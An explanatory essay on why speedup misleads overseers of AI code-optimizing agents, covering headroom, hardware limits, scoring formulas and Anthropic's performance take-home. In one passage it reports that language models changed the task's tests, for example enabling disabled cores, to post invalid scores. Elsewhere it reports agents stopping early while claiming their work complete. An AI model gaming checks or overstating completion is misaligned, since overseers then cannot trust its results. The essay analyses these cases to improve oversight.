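# Judging an AI Optimizer's Result by Its Distance from the Best Achievable Result

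## Why a large speedup can be a poor result

An optimizing agent is an AI system that independently changes a program, model or design over many steps to improve a measured score. In 2026 such agents rewrite the low-level code that runs on graphics processors, tune the servers behind language models and work on training other models, often for hours with little supervision. When an agent finishes, it usually reports a gain over its starting point, such as code that runs ten times faster than before. The overseer, the person or system that decides whether to accept the work, also needs to know how much better the result could have been. The reported gain does not show this, because a mediocre result can have the same gain as an excellent one, or even a larger gain.

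The clearest cases come from kernels, which are small programs that each do one computation on a processor, such as a matrix multiplication. Their runtime is easy to measure, and the hardware limits how short it can be.

### What the agent hands back

An AI optimizer proposes a change, runs it, measures the result and revises. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a set of optimization tasks for Arm processors, gives each agent a correct but plain kernel to start from and three tools. One compiles the agent's code on the target machine, one runs it and reports its correctness and speed, and one shows the machine instructions the compiler produced. The agent has forty tool calls and is scored on its fastest correct version. *EngineTailor* (2026) describes a larger system for speeding up inference engines, the programs that run trained models. A manager agent picks one measured bottleneck,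 and a worker agent edits its own copy of the engine and returns the change with its measurements. A protected part of the system then repeats the measurements independently and accepts or rejects the change.

When the agent finishes, the overseer is left with changed code, test results and a speedup, which is the baseline runtime divided by the new runtime. The baseline is the solution the agent started from. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) reports the speedup only after hidden correctness tests and treats it as an "environment-conditioned claim", true of one workload on one machine with one compiler. Some overseers look at little besides the speedup. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), people wrote the evaluation rules and stepped in when the search reached a plateau, but they did not review or edit the kernel code. This saves scarce specialists' time but makes the verdict depend heavily on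 the speedup.

### What the ratio leaves out

The optimum is the best result achievable under the stated rules (same outputs, same accuracy, same machine), whether or not anyone knows what it is. Headroom is how much better the optimum is than a given solution. For runtimes, we can express headroom as a ratio, so a kernel that takes 100 milliseconds when 1 is possible has a headroom of 100. A result's distance from the optimum is the same ratio for the agent's finished work, the new runtime divided by the optimal runtime. A distance of 1 means no further speedup is possible.

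Dividing the top and the bottom of the speedup by the optimum changes nothing in its value, and it gives:

speedup = baseline runtime / new runtime = (baseline runtime / optimum) / (new runtime / optimum)

The speedup is the baseline's headroom divided by the result's distance from the optimum, so we can't work out either quantity from the speedup alone. A speedup of 10 could mean that the baseline had a headroom of 10 and the result is optimal, or that the baseline had a headroom of 1,000 and the result is still 100 times slower than the optimum.

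Two hypothetical kernels each have an optimal runtime of 1 millisecond. An agent cuts kernel A from 100 milliseconds to 10, a tenfold speedup, but the result still takes ten times as long as the optimum. Another agent gets kernel B within 5% of the optimum by cutting it from 1.25 milliseconds to 1.05, a speedup of only 1.19x. An overseer who sees only the speedups will praise A and send B back for more work, even though A has far more room to improve. No agent could have achieved more than a 1.25x speedup on kernel B, because a speedup can't exceed the baseline's headroom, which is its runtime divided by the optimum.

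Another common measure is the gap closed, the share of the difference between baseline and optimum that a result removes. Kernel A closes 90 of 99 milliseconds, or 91%, and kernel B closes 0.20 of 0.25, or 80%. A looks better on this measure too, even though it takes ten times as long as the optimum. A slow enough baseline inflates both the speedup and the gap closed.

The speedup is still useful. Saving 90 milliseconds per call is a good reason to replace the old kernel with the new one. The speedup also correctly ranks results that share a task and a baseline, because the baseline's headroom is the same for all of them. It is misleading when used to compare results across tasks, or to judge from a single result how good the work is.

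A real case closely resembles the invented one. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, Chun (2026) had agents work for twelve days to optimize three kernels of a language model on a new accelerator chip from FuriosaAI. Chun used a "peak" as a stand-in for the optimum, defined as the fewest processor cycles needed just to move each kernel's weights out of memory.

| Kernel | Baseline / peak | Speedup | Final result / peak |
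|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projection | 4.6 | 3.75 | 1.22 |
| Attention output projection | 14.0 | 11.17 | 1.25 |
| Feed-forward block | 21.3 | 19.16 | 1.11 |

The speedups differ by a factor of five, but the kernels ended at almost the same distance from their peaks. The kernel with a speedup of 3.75 ended slightly nearer its peak than the one with 11.17. The speedups differ mostly because some of the supplied baselines were slower than others, as Chun points out. The last column is approximate because the peak is a planning figure, not a proven bound, but an error of a few percent there would not make speedup a good measure of quality.

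In *KernelShift*, one of the agents tested had a larger speedup over the starting code on the set of kernels where it did worse against existing code. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, made six kernels about 20 times faster than the compiled starting code, but they ran at only 0.70 times the speed of versions that Arm's engineers had written by hand. On 23 kernels from ncnn, a general-purpose library, its code was about 11 times faster than the starting code and ran at 2.57 times the speed of the library's versions. On a wider set of GPU problems, *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between speedup and distance from the hardware limit.

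### What anyone can know about the optimum

The identity would be enough to judge a result if overseers knew the optimum, but they rarely do. They may have a best known result, which is the best valid result anyone has produced; the optimum is at least that good. They may also have a limit, a value that no valid result can beat, given stated assumptions. For a runtime, the limit is a lower bound, such as the time the processor needs to read the input data once. When lower values are better, the optimum lies somewhere from the limit up to the best known result, and usually nobody knows it more precisely than that.

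A range for the optimum can be enough to judge a result. Suppose kernel A takes 10 milliseconds, its overseer has computed a lower limit of 0.5, and another team's kernel takes 2. The optimum is then between 0.5 and 2 milliseconds, so A takes 5 to 20 times as long as it should, and the overseer can reject it without knowing the exact optimum. Suppose kernel B takes 1.05 milliseconds, which nobody has beaten, and its computed limit is 0.9. Then B is at most 17% slower than the optimum. Without the computed limit and the other team's kernel, A's 10 milliseconds would be the best known result and the only lower limit would be zero, so A could be optimal or could take 1,000 times as long as the optimum.

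Some older branches of optimization routinely report both ends of the interval. Solvers for mixed-integer problems, planning problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers, track the objective value U of the best solution found so far and a proven lower bound L on the minimum. They usually stop when the gap (U − L)/|L| falls below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the solution is then certainly within 1% of the minimum. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) adds that the solver may have found that solution some time before stopping, in which case it spent the remaining time raising L. By contrast, a kernel agent's search usually moves only the upper end of the interval. It can find faster and faster kernels without producing any evidence about how much faster a kernel could be.

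*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the instructions given to a fixed language model. It defines headroom as the best score reachable by changing only those instructions, minus the baseline score. The paper calls headroom generally unobservable, and a better prompt establishes only a lower bound on it. The same applies to kernels. A speedup of 10 shows that the baseline had a headroom of at least 10, but not how much headroom remains.

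A speedup is easier to judge against a reference, meaning a strong solution from a library, an expert or another search. (Papers use the word loosely. In *SOL-ExecBench*, the "reference" is a readable program that defines the correct answer, and Lin and colleagues warn against treating it as a strong performance baseline.) In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had two hours and one GPU to make a language-model server as fast as they could. The best agent reached 8.08 times the speed of a naive baseline, averaged over four kinds of load. On the same measure, a widely used serving program called vLLM reached 4.05 with its default settings, and an automatic search over those settings reached 11.53 in the same two hours without an agent. A speedup at least 1.4 times as large as the best agent's was therefore possible. Stronger models have been released since that test, but their speedups would also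 need to be compared with a reference.

*RLPF* (2026) trains a model to write fast code by rewarding measured performance, and reports that 44.4% of the model's solutions that beat the baseline were still slower than an expert's reference. Removing redundant work or calling a library function is often enough to beat a baseline, but matching the expert may require a different algorithm or memory layout.

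### Why overseers are exposed

Speedups are measured much more carefully than headroom. On the final version of the grading system that Chun used, repeated readings of the same kernel typically varied by 0.24% to 0.70%, and the agents' acceptance test compared each candidate with the current best over as many as eleven paired runs. An overseer can know the speedup to within about a percent without having measured the headroom at all, and an estimate of the headroom may be off by a factor of ten. The overseer then tends to judge the result by the speedup because that number is more precise.

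An agent's decision to stop is weak evidence that its result is close to the best achievable, though an overseer without a measurement may rely on it. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Agents ended 66% of the runs early, at a median of about a third of the budget, and claimed the work was complete in 86.7% of those cases. The study compared each of these runs with runs of the same model on the same task that were within five points of it when it stopped and were still going. The continuing runs gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, and 7.2 on a second benchmark. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved the score.

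Newer models do not obviously do better. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let 28 models optimize 30 kernels each with no budget limit, and had an AI analyst read the record of every session. It judged 6 of the 840 stops justified. A stop counted as justified only if the agent argued that no more could be gained, the argument held, and the agent had not carried on for long after its last improvement. Three failed attempts after that improvement were enough to disqualify a session, though many engineers would consider them a reasonable check. A second AI analyst reread 180 of the sessions and agreed on this label only 75% of the time, so the figure of 6 is uncertain. The more useful finding is that OpenAI's models and two of the Gemini models mostly stopped without giving any such argument, which leaves an overseer with no reasoning to check. An argument can also be wrong. In *Designing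 AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes an agent that stopped because it wrongly believed a memory bottleneck was insurmountable.

On well-studied problems, other people's knowledge makes up for these gaps. Engineers have tuned matrix multiplication on common processors for decades, so comparing a poor result with an existing library soon exposes it. Agents now also work on problems where nobody has that knowledge. The chip in Chun's study had a sparsely documented programming language and almost no expert kernels, so the agents wrote their own summary of the manual and their own tests of the hardware. The standard for judging their work therefore came from the same process as the work itself. One of the tests showed that two halves of the chip together loaded weights only 1.47 times as fast as one half alone. Anyone who had simply doubled the single rate would have set the peak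 too high and misjudged every result against it.

Chun's agents had one outside check because they were in a competition. Their final score ranked seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard, so at least six teams had done better. A company that optimizes code for its own unreleased chip has no leaderboard. Its agents may also do weaker work. In *KernelShift*, agents that beat general-purpose libraries on Arm's established instructions fell far behind expert code on Arm's newest ones. Without that expert code for comparison, the overseer would have seen only the speedup over the starting code.

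## One task followed from 147,734 cycles to under 1,000

Anthropic used to give performance engineering candidates an optimization task small enough to analyze by hand, and anyone has been able to try it since January 2026. People and agents have made its program about 150 times faster. Several times, someone reasonably calculated that little was left to gain, but a later program beat the calculated figure.

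Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimization team, designed the test as a four-hour exercise, and about 1,000 candidates completed it over a year and a half. Claude Opus 4 then did better than almost all of them in the same time. Hume shortened the test to two hours and gave candidates faster code to start from. This worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result for two hours. Anthropic then released the original test as an open challenge with no time limit.

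### The machine and the task

The processor exists only as a Python simulator that counts clock cycles exactly. Each cycle has a fixed number of slots for each kind of instruction: 12 for arithmetic on single numbers, 6 for arithmetic on vectors of eight numbers, 2 for loads from main memory, 2 for stores, and 1 for "flow" operations, which include choosing between two values. The supplied code does one small operation at a time and leaves nearly all the slots empty.

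The program moves 256 inputs down a binary tree with 11 levels. Level 0 has one node, level 10 has 1,024, and each node holds a random number. At each step, the program combines an input's current value with the number at its node, using the bitwise operation XOR, and then hashes the result with a fixed six-stage scrambling function. The input then moves to the left child if the hashed value is even and to the right child if it is odd. After the bottom level, the input returns to the top. Each input takes 16 steps, so it visits all 11 levels once and levels 0 to 4 again. The inputs don't affect one another, so the program can advance many of them at once.

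### The scores

The supplied code takes 147,734 cycles. Claude Opus 4 reduced this to 2,164 after many hours in an internal harness that lets a model use much more computation than usual on one problem. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 in a casual session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 1,363 after many hours in an improved version of the harness.

Outsiders soon did better. In February, an engineer reached 1,218 cycles (*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, 2026). In April, *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,103 from four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that shared their notes and code. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reached 1,138 within 100 iterations by having one agent repeatedly revise the search procedure used by another part of the system. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard for the task, and its *About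 the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* gives 999 cycles for a single four-hour run of Claude Fable 5. The lowest of these results, 960 cycles, came in October from *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 5.

| Result | Cycles | Speedup over 147,734 | Cycles / 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 | 68 | 2.25 |
| Opus 4.5, casual session | 1,790 | 83 | 1.86 |
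| Opus 4.5, 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 | 94 | 1.64 |
| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 | 99 | 1.55 |
| Opus 4.5, improved harness | 1,363 | 108 | 1.42 |
| One engineer | 1,218 | 121 | 1.27 |
| Four Opus 4.6 agents | 1,103 | 134 | 1.15 |
| Fable 5, one four-hour run | 999 | 148 | 1.04 |
| Opus 5 in AgentDiscover | 960 | 154 | 1.00 |

The last column uses 960 in place of the optimum. The optimum may be lower, so the true distances may be larger than the figures shown.

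Opus 4.5 started from code that takes 18,532 cycles, not 147,734. Anthropic (2026) explains in the challenge's public repository that the Claude models in Hume's list worked on the two-hour version, which starts from this faster code, while the public version goes back to the slower code. Opus 4.5's 1,363-cycle program is therefore 108 times faster than the public baseline but 13.6 times faster than the code it started from, and it is 36% slower than the program Fable 5 wrote. The share of the gap closed is no more informative here, because Opus 4's program closes 99.2% of the gap between the public baseline and 960 cycles but takes more than twice as long as the best program.

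Qu and colleagues called 1,363 the best known result and based their score on it. But Anthropic had said in January that the best human solution was substantially better and had declined to give the number, so outsiders can't tell when, or whether, an agent overtook the best human. Anthropic also reports that none of the solutions below 1,300 cycles it received on the first day were valid, because in each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. One such change is to switch on extra processor cores that the task deliberately disables.

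### The limit of 2,048 cycles

For each of the 256 inputs, the program fetches the number at the current node at each of 16 steps, or 4,096 numbers in total. The processor loads two per cycle, so the fetching alone takes at least 2,048 cycles.

Copying the tree into the processor's fast scratch memory beforehand doesn't avoid this, because an instruction that reads scratch memory has to name a fixed location, and the program doesn't know which node an input will reach until it has computed the hash. Only a load from main memory accepts a computed address. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* derives the same 2,048 and describes being stuck on these loads. *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026) calls the "2,000 cycle barrier" a white whale. Both engineers eventually got below 2,000 cycles, finishing at 1,474 and 1,524.

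The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every step of every input needs its own load. At level 0 all the inputs are at the same node, so one load serves all 256. Level 1 has two nodes. The program can load both numbers once, keep them, and pick one for each input according to whether its last hashed value was even or odd. One flow operation makes this choice for eight inputs. Level 2 has four possible numbers, so narrowing them to one takes three choices, and level 3 takes seven. In general, level *k* takes 2^*k* − 1 choices for each group of eight inputs, so the method soon takes too many operations, and the program goes back to loading on the deeper levels.

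The author of *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* made these replacements one level at a time and measured each version. Every replaced level removes two of the 16 steps' loads, because the inputs pass through the upper levels twice. This gives a new minimum for the loading each time:

| Version | Steps that still load | Minimum cycles for loading | Measured cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value loaded | 16 | 2,048 | 2,107 |
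| Level 0 kept in a register | 14 | 1,792 | 1,860 |
| Level 1 also replaced | 12 | 1,536 | 1,722 |
| Level 2 also replaced | 10 | 1,280 | 1,655 |
| Level 3 also replaced, inputs reordered | 8 | 1,024 | 1,548 |

The first two versions take 59 and 68 cycles more than their loads require. The last takes 524 more, so by then something other than loads was limiting the program. Most of the remaining improvement came from the arithmetic. Moving work from the six vector slots to the twelve single-number slots, which had been idle, cut the total from 1,498 to 1,240 cycles.

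Selections can also replace some fetches beyond those four levels. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, another engineer's analysis, treats the task as 512 fetches of eight numbers each and finds that selections can profitably replace more than 280 of them. Replacing 280 leaves 1,856 loads, which take 928 cycles. Each cycle has only one flow slot, so some of the extra selections have to run in arithmetic slots.

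### A search that stopped near 2,160

*Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* describes an attempt with OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary search program that repeatedly has a language model modify earlier solutions, tests the new versions and keeps the good ones for further changes. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it went from 147,734 cycles to 2,160 in twelve iterations. The first 15 iterations took about half an hour and cost $3. Thirty more took another two hours and brought the count down to 2,156. Of the 22 working programs from those thirty iterations, 13 took between 2,156 and 2,183 cycles.

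The load limit is a plausible explanation. A program that loads every tree value can't take fewer than 2,048 cycles, and the careful version in the table above took 2,107, so a search that never tried replacing loads should level off slightly above that. Opus 4, a different model in a different harness, also ended there, at 2,164. The explanation is easy to test by counting the tree loads in the 2,156-cycle program. A count of 4,096 would mean that loads account for 95% of its running time, while a much lower count would mean the search got stuck for some other reason.

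An overseer who trusted the computed limit of 2,048 cycles would have been misled into thinking that a program taking 2,156 cycles was at most 5% slower than the optimum. That program takes 2.25 times as long as the best known one.

Other plateaus on the same task have nothing to do with loads. When Qu and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6, it made 363 attempts and stopped improving at 2,740 cycles, about 630 more than the minimum for a program that loads everything. Claude Code got stuck at around 2,700 cycles for the engineer who finished at 1,474, and it improved only after he worked out a better design and told it what to build. A flat curve can therefore mean that a search has nearly exhausted its approach or that it is using the approach badly, and the overseer can't tell which from the curve alone. On this task, neither kind of plateau was close to the optimum.

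### The limit of 1,092 cycles

Once the loads are out of the way, the arithmetic seems to set the limit. The author of *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* counted the operations that one input needs at one step:

- 1 to combine its value with the node's number;
- 12 for the hash, whose six stages take three operations each, except that a fused instruction (a multiplication and an addition in one) reduces three of the stages to a single operation;
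- 3 to find the next node: one to test whether the value is odd, one to double the node's index and one to add the result of the test.

That makes 16 operations per input per step, or 65,536 for 256 inputs over 16 steps. Six vector slots, each handling eight numbers, and twelve single-number slots can together do 60 operations per cycle. At that rate, the work takes about 1,092 cycles, and only if every arithmetic slot is busy in every cycle.

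The author called this a lower bound only "assuming we compute exactly as described", but it still influenced the decision to stop. At 1,218 cycles the program was within 12% of the figure, and its author expected quickly diminishing returns from further work. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, written at about the same time, said that fewer than 1,000 cycles was possible. Fable 5 and then Opus 5 achieved this, showing that the 1,218-cycle program was at least 27% slower than the optimum.

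The limit of 1,092 cycles applies only to a method that uses 16 operations per input per step. Other methods can produce the same output on the same machine with fewer. The fused instruction can double the index and add the test result together, which leaves 15 operations and lowers the limit to 1,024. Two of the steps don't need to compute a next node, because every input returns to the top after the bottom level and goes nowhere after the last step. Leaving out that work lowers the limit to about 1,007. A program that finishes in 960 cycles can do at most 57,600 arithmetic operations, or about 14 per input per step, so it must save still more or move some of the work to the flow slot.

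One of the agents in Qu and colleagues' study made a similar calculation about its own program. At 1,181 cycles, it recorded in its shared notes that the vector slots had 6,944 operations to do at six per cycle, which set a "floor" of 1,158 cycles. The single-number slots had a floor of only 1,046, so the agent proposed moving some work to them. Spreading the same work perfectly over both kinds of slot would give about 1,135. The team of agents finished at 1,103, so it must also have found a way to do less arithmetic or to do some of it elsewhere. The 1,158 floor was useful for deciding what to try next because it showed which slots were full, but it was not the best achievable result, since the same run went below it.

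All four agents ended at exactly 1,103 cycles, but their agreement is weak evidence that this is the lowest achievable count, because they could read each other's code and two thirds of their new records built on another agent's version. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' result is 13% lower.

### What happened when Hume named a target

Hume watched Opus 4.5 work on the two-hour version through Claude Code. In under an hour, it solved the first bottlenecks, made the usual small optimizations and passed Anthropic's hiring threshold. It then stopped, concluding that memory bandwidth ruled out further progress. Hume says most human candidates reach the same conclusion. After he told the model what cycle count was possible, it eventually found the trick that gets around the bandwidth bottleneck. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best human score for that time.

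Hume doesn't give the cycle count at which the model stopped or the count he told it. The bottleneck was probably the 2,048-cycle load limit, and the session was probably the one listed at 1,790 cycles. At two loads per cycle, a 1,790-cycle program can do at most 3,580 loads, so it must have avoided at least 516 of the 4,096.

The episode shows that the model could do what it had just judged impossible. An overseer who accepted the explanation, which most experienced engineers would have found convincing, would have settled for a result that the same model could improve within the hour.

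It is much weaker evidence that the number made the difference. In the same message, Hume also told the model that its conclusion was wrong and set it working again. An instruction to keep looking might have been enough, as might a new session with no memory of the earlier conclusion. Farahbakhsh and colleagues restart their agent regularly, partly because agents tend to stick to their earlier reasoning, and report that this helps it find new ideas. Hume doesn't describe comparing the target with either alternative. The same model did reach 1,579 cycles in two hours in the harness, which suggests that it could get past the bottleneck without human help, though the harness may have supplied its own target. One session with one model also can't show how often agents stop for a bad reason, or how often a target would get them to continue successfully.

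Hume could also tell the model that solutions existed far below the cycle count where it gave up, because he had seen the work of about a thousand candidates. Without such knowledge, an overseer might set the best known result as the target, but that may be too easy. Qu and colleagues told their agents that the best known count was 1,363, and instructed an agent working alone never to stop until it had matched or beaten the best score. It finished at 1,350, while four agents running the same model reached 1,103. The engineer who reached 1,474 was aiming at Anthropic's hiring threshold of 1,487, and had grown tired of the problem by then. The target is not the only possible explanation, since the lone agent made only 56 attempts to the team's 596 and may have run out of time. Still, the lone agent and the engineer both finished within 1% of their targets, which were at least 40% above the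 best result now known.

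## Choosing a score that shows what is left to gain

People working on Hume's task can compare cycle counts directly because the task has only one program and one machine. An overseer with fifty different kernels needs a score that means the same thing for each. Most published scores combine three runtimes: the baseline's (Tb), the result's (Tk) and the optimum's (Topt). They often use a computed hardware limit (Tsol) in place of the optimum's runtime. Some of these scores rank kernel A, which takes ten times its optimal runtime, above kernel B, which is within 5% of optimal.

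### Six scores for the same two kernels

In the table below, h is the baseline's headroom, Tb / Topt, and d is the result's distance from the optimum, Tk / Topt. Kernel A has h = 100 and d = 10. Kernel B has h = 1.25 and d = 1.05.

| Score | Formula | Using h and d | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | Tb / Tk | h / d | 10 | 1.19 |
| Speedup above a threshold of 2 | Tb / Tk > 2 | h / d > 2 | yes | no |
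| Optimum over result | Topt / Tk | 1 / d | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Gap closed | (Tb − Tk) / (Tb − Topt) | (h − d) / (h − 1) | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Gap closed, logarithmic | log(Tb / Tk) / log(Tb / Topt) | 1 − log d / log h | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| SOL score | (Tb − Tsol) / ((Tk − Tsol) + (Tb − Tsol)) | (h − 1) / ((d − 1) + (h − 1)) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The threshold comes from Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, who introduced a score called fast_p. For N tasks,

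fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup greater than p) / N

fast_0 is the share of kernels that are correct, and fast_1 is the share that are correct and beat the baseline. Raising p makes the test harder, and on some tasks impossible. Kernel B's baseline has a headroom of 1.25, so even a perfect kernel B fails at p = 1.25. A fast_2 of 60% could therefore come from an agent that found the optimum on every task. The score also depends heavily on the baseline. On KernelBench's simplest tasks, kernels written by the model DeepSeek R1 had a fast_1 of 12% against the ordinary mode of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and 38% against PyTorch's compiler. The compiler is sometimes slower than the ordinary mode on small kernels.

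The ratio of optimum to result is the only score in the table that does not use the baseline. When the optimum is unknown, an overseer can calculate the ratio twice, once with the limit in place of the optimum and once with the best known result.

*CUDABench* (2026) uses this kind of ratio, dividing the arithmetic rate a kernel achieves by the highest rate the hardware allows it. The result can be misleading. In one example, an optimized kernel ran at 295.2 billion operations per second and scored 78.6%, while the original ran at 115.4 billion and scored 0.4%. The optimized kernel's rate was 2.6 times as high, but its score was almost 200 times as high. The likely reason is that the two kernels had different ceilings, since the highest allowed rate depends on how much data a kernel moves per operation. A ratio shows what is left to gain only if every kernel for the same task has the same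 ceiling.

The logarithmic gap closed measures progress in factors instead of milliseconds. Kernel A's baseline was 100 times slower than the optimum, which is two factors of ten, and the agent achieved one of them. The second factor would save only 9 of the 99 milliseconds between the baseline and the optimum, so the ordinary gap closed is already 0.91 without it.

The SOL score (short for "speed of light", engineers' name for the hardware limit) is 0.5 when the result is as fast as the baseline and 1 when it reaches the limit. It is really the gap closed on a different scale. With the same baseline and limit in both formulas,

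SOL score = 1 / (2 − gap closed)

The two scores therefore always rank results in the same order, and both put A above B. Lin and colleagues, who designed the SOL score, support it with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores on their tasks. But both scores used the PyTorch code as the baseline on those tasks, so the formulas alone would produce a high correlation.

### What a slow baseline does to the score

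Suppose kernel A's result stays at 10 milliseconds and its optimum at 1, and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline | Speedup | Optimum / result | Gap closed | Logarithmic gap closed | SOL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 100 ms | 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 20 ms | 2 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 10 ms | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The same kernel can have a SOL score of 0.50 or 0.99, depending on the baseline. A poor baseline brings back the error that the score was meant to remove, because a large speedup guarantees a high score. The optimal runtime can't be less than zero, so a result with a speedup of s has a gap closed of at least 1 − 1/s and a SOL score of at least s / (s + 1). A tenfold speedup therefore guarantees a gap closed of at least 0.90 and a SOL score of at least 0.91, however much faster the kernel could still be.

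When the baseline is slow, the optimum also barely affects these scores. If A's optimum is somewhere between 0.5 and 2 milliseconds, its gap closed is between 0.90 and 0.92, a narrow range even though the optimum is uncertain by a factor of four. The logarithmic version has much less of this problem. With that version, a kernel ten times slower than the optimum would score 0.9 only if the baseline were ten billion times slower than the optimum.

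Lin and colleagues avoid much of the problem by choosing a better baseline. They had agents optimize each of SOL-ExecBench's readable PyTorch programs over several rounds and used the fastest valid version as the baseline. A score above 0.5 therefore means that a kernel beats one that is already optimized. The agents' kernels had a median score of 0.732 when measured against the PyTorch programs, but they score exactly 0.5 as the new baseline. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, and outsiders can't convert them because the baseline kernels are unpublished.

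Even an optimized baseline goes out of date. In November 2026, the kernels in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) were on average 4.40 times faster than SOL-ExecBench's official baseline over 209 tasks. A kernel with that speedup has a SOL score of at least 0.81, even if it is still far from the limit. A day earlier, the project's kernels were 4.47 times faster than that baseline and 11.2 times faster than the output of PyTorch's compiler. The two speedups differ mostly because the compiler's code is about 2.1 times slower than the official baseline.

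### Averaging over tasks

An agent that produced both kernel A and kernel B would have an average speedup of 5.6, 3.5 or 2.1, depending on whether the overseer uses the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. Dividing the total baseline runtime by the total new runtime gives 9.2.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of normalized results is misleading and recommended the geometric mean. *KernelGenBench* (2026) gives an example in which one task becomes twice as fast and another takes twice as long. The arithmetic mean of the two speedups, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which looks like progress, while the geometric mean is 1.

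*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) shows that the geometric mean also has the advantage of ranking two systems the same way whichever baseline is used, because the baseline cancels out. The geometric mean of the speedups equals the geometric mean of h divided by the geometric mean of d. Agents working on the same tasks have the same h on each task, so the agent with the higher geometric mean speedup is closer to the optimum on average.

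Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't follow total time. In his example, one computer runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and another takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, but the first computer takes 1,001 seconds in total and the second takes 110. Smith's rule is to add up the times before normalizing.

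An overseer who wants to know how much time a server will save should use total time, weighted by how often each kernel runs. An overseer judging the agent's work across unrelated tasks should use the geometric mean, since a slow task isn't more important just because it is slow. Total time can also hide slowdowns. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) points out that speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.5, even though one case got slower. This seems to be rare in practice. Of 175 submissions that cut total time by a factor of at least 1.25, eight slowed down at least one case. A separate rule against slowdowns is enough to catch them.

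Lin and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the SOL scores, reasoning that all the scores are on the same scale from 0 to 1. But the scale depends on the baseline. Making kernel A optimal would take another tenfold speedup and raise its SOL score by 0.08, while making kernel B optimal would take only a 5% speedup and raise its score by 0.17. An agent maximizing the average should therefore work on B rather than A.

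A single extreme task can dominate some averages. The largest speedup in *CompoundingKernel* is 1,062. In an arithmetic mean over 209 tasks, it alone would contribute 5.1, more than the geometric mean of the whole set. It raises the geometric mean by only about 3% compared with no speedup on that task. *AdaExplore* (2026) caps every speedup at 10 for this reason. This is reasonable, since an extreme speedup is often due to a wasteful baseline. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* announcement describes a task on which several models achieved a speedup of more than 12. The baseline expanded a single diagonal into a full matrix, which was nearly all zeros, and then did a complete matrix multiplication.

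The harmonic mean has the opposite weakness, because very low scores dominate it. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-fficiency, a 498-task benchmark that divides the agent's speedup on each task by an expert's and takes the harmonic mean of the results. The worst ten tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each agent's score. When Chen and colleagues limited how much one bad task could count, six of the eight agents changed rank, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third.

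Comparing an agent with an expert on each task reduces the influence of easy tasks. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) subtract the expert's speedup from the agent's in *FORMULACODE*. Of the seven agents they tested, the one with the highest mean speedup, 1.099, came fourth on this measure, and the one that came first had a mean speedup of 1.054. They explain that large gains on easy tasks had inflated the mean speedups, and that experts usually made large gains on those tasks too.

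Averages also depend on how the overseer counts failures. Suppose an agent makes half of its kernels four times faster and breaks the other half. *HPC-Bench* (2026) gives incorrect code a speedup of 0, which would make the arithmetic mean 2 and the geometric mean 0. *AscendGYM* (2026) keeps the original code when the agent finds no improvement and counts a speedup of 1, which would make the geometric mean 2. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) leaves failed tasks out of the mean, which would make it 4, and reports the success rate, here 50%, beside it.

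Scoring a broken kernel as a speedup of 1 makes sense because a sensible overseer would keep the old kernel. A mean over successes alone favors agents that fail the hard tasks, so the success rate should be reported with it. To compare two setups, Budanaz and colleagues use only the tasks that both solved. In SOL-ExecBench, a broken kernel scores 0 but an unchanged baseline would score 0.5, so breaking the kernel lowers the score by as much as going from the baseline to the limit would raise it.

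### Scores above 1

The ratio of optimum to result can't exceed 1, but the score can if the overseer replaces the optimum with another reference point. On Hume's task, Qu and colleagues took 1,363 cycles as the best known result. Measured against that figure, the 1,103-cycle program scores 1.24 and the 960-cycle program scores 1.42. SWE-fficiency measures results against an expert's code, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 1 on 258 of the 498 tasks. A score of 1 there means only that the agent did as well as the expert, so further improvement may be possible.

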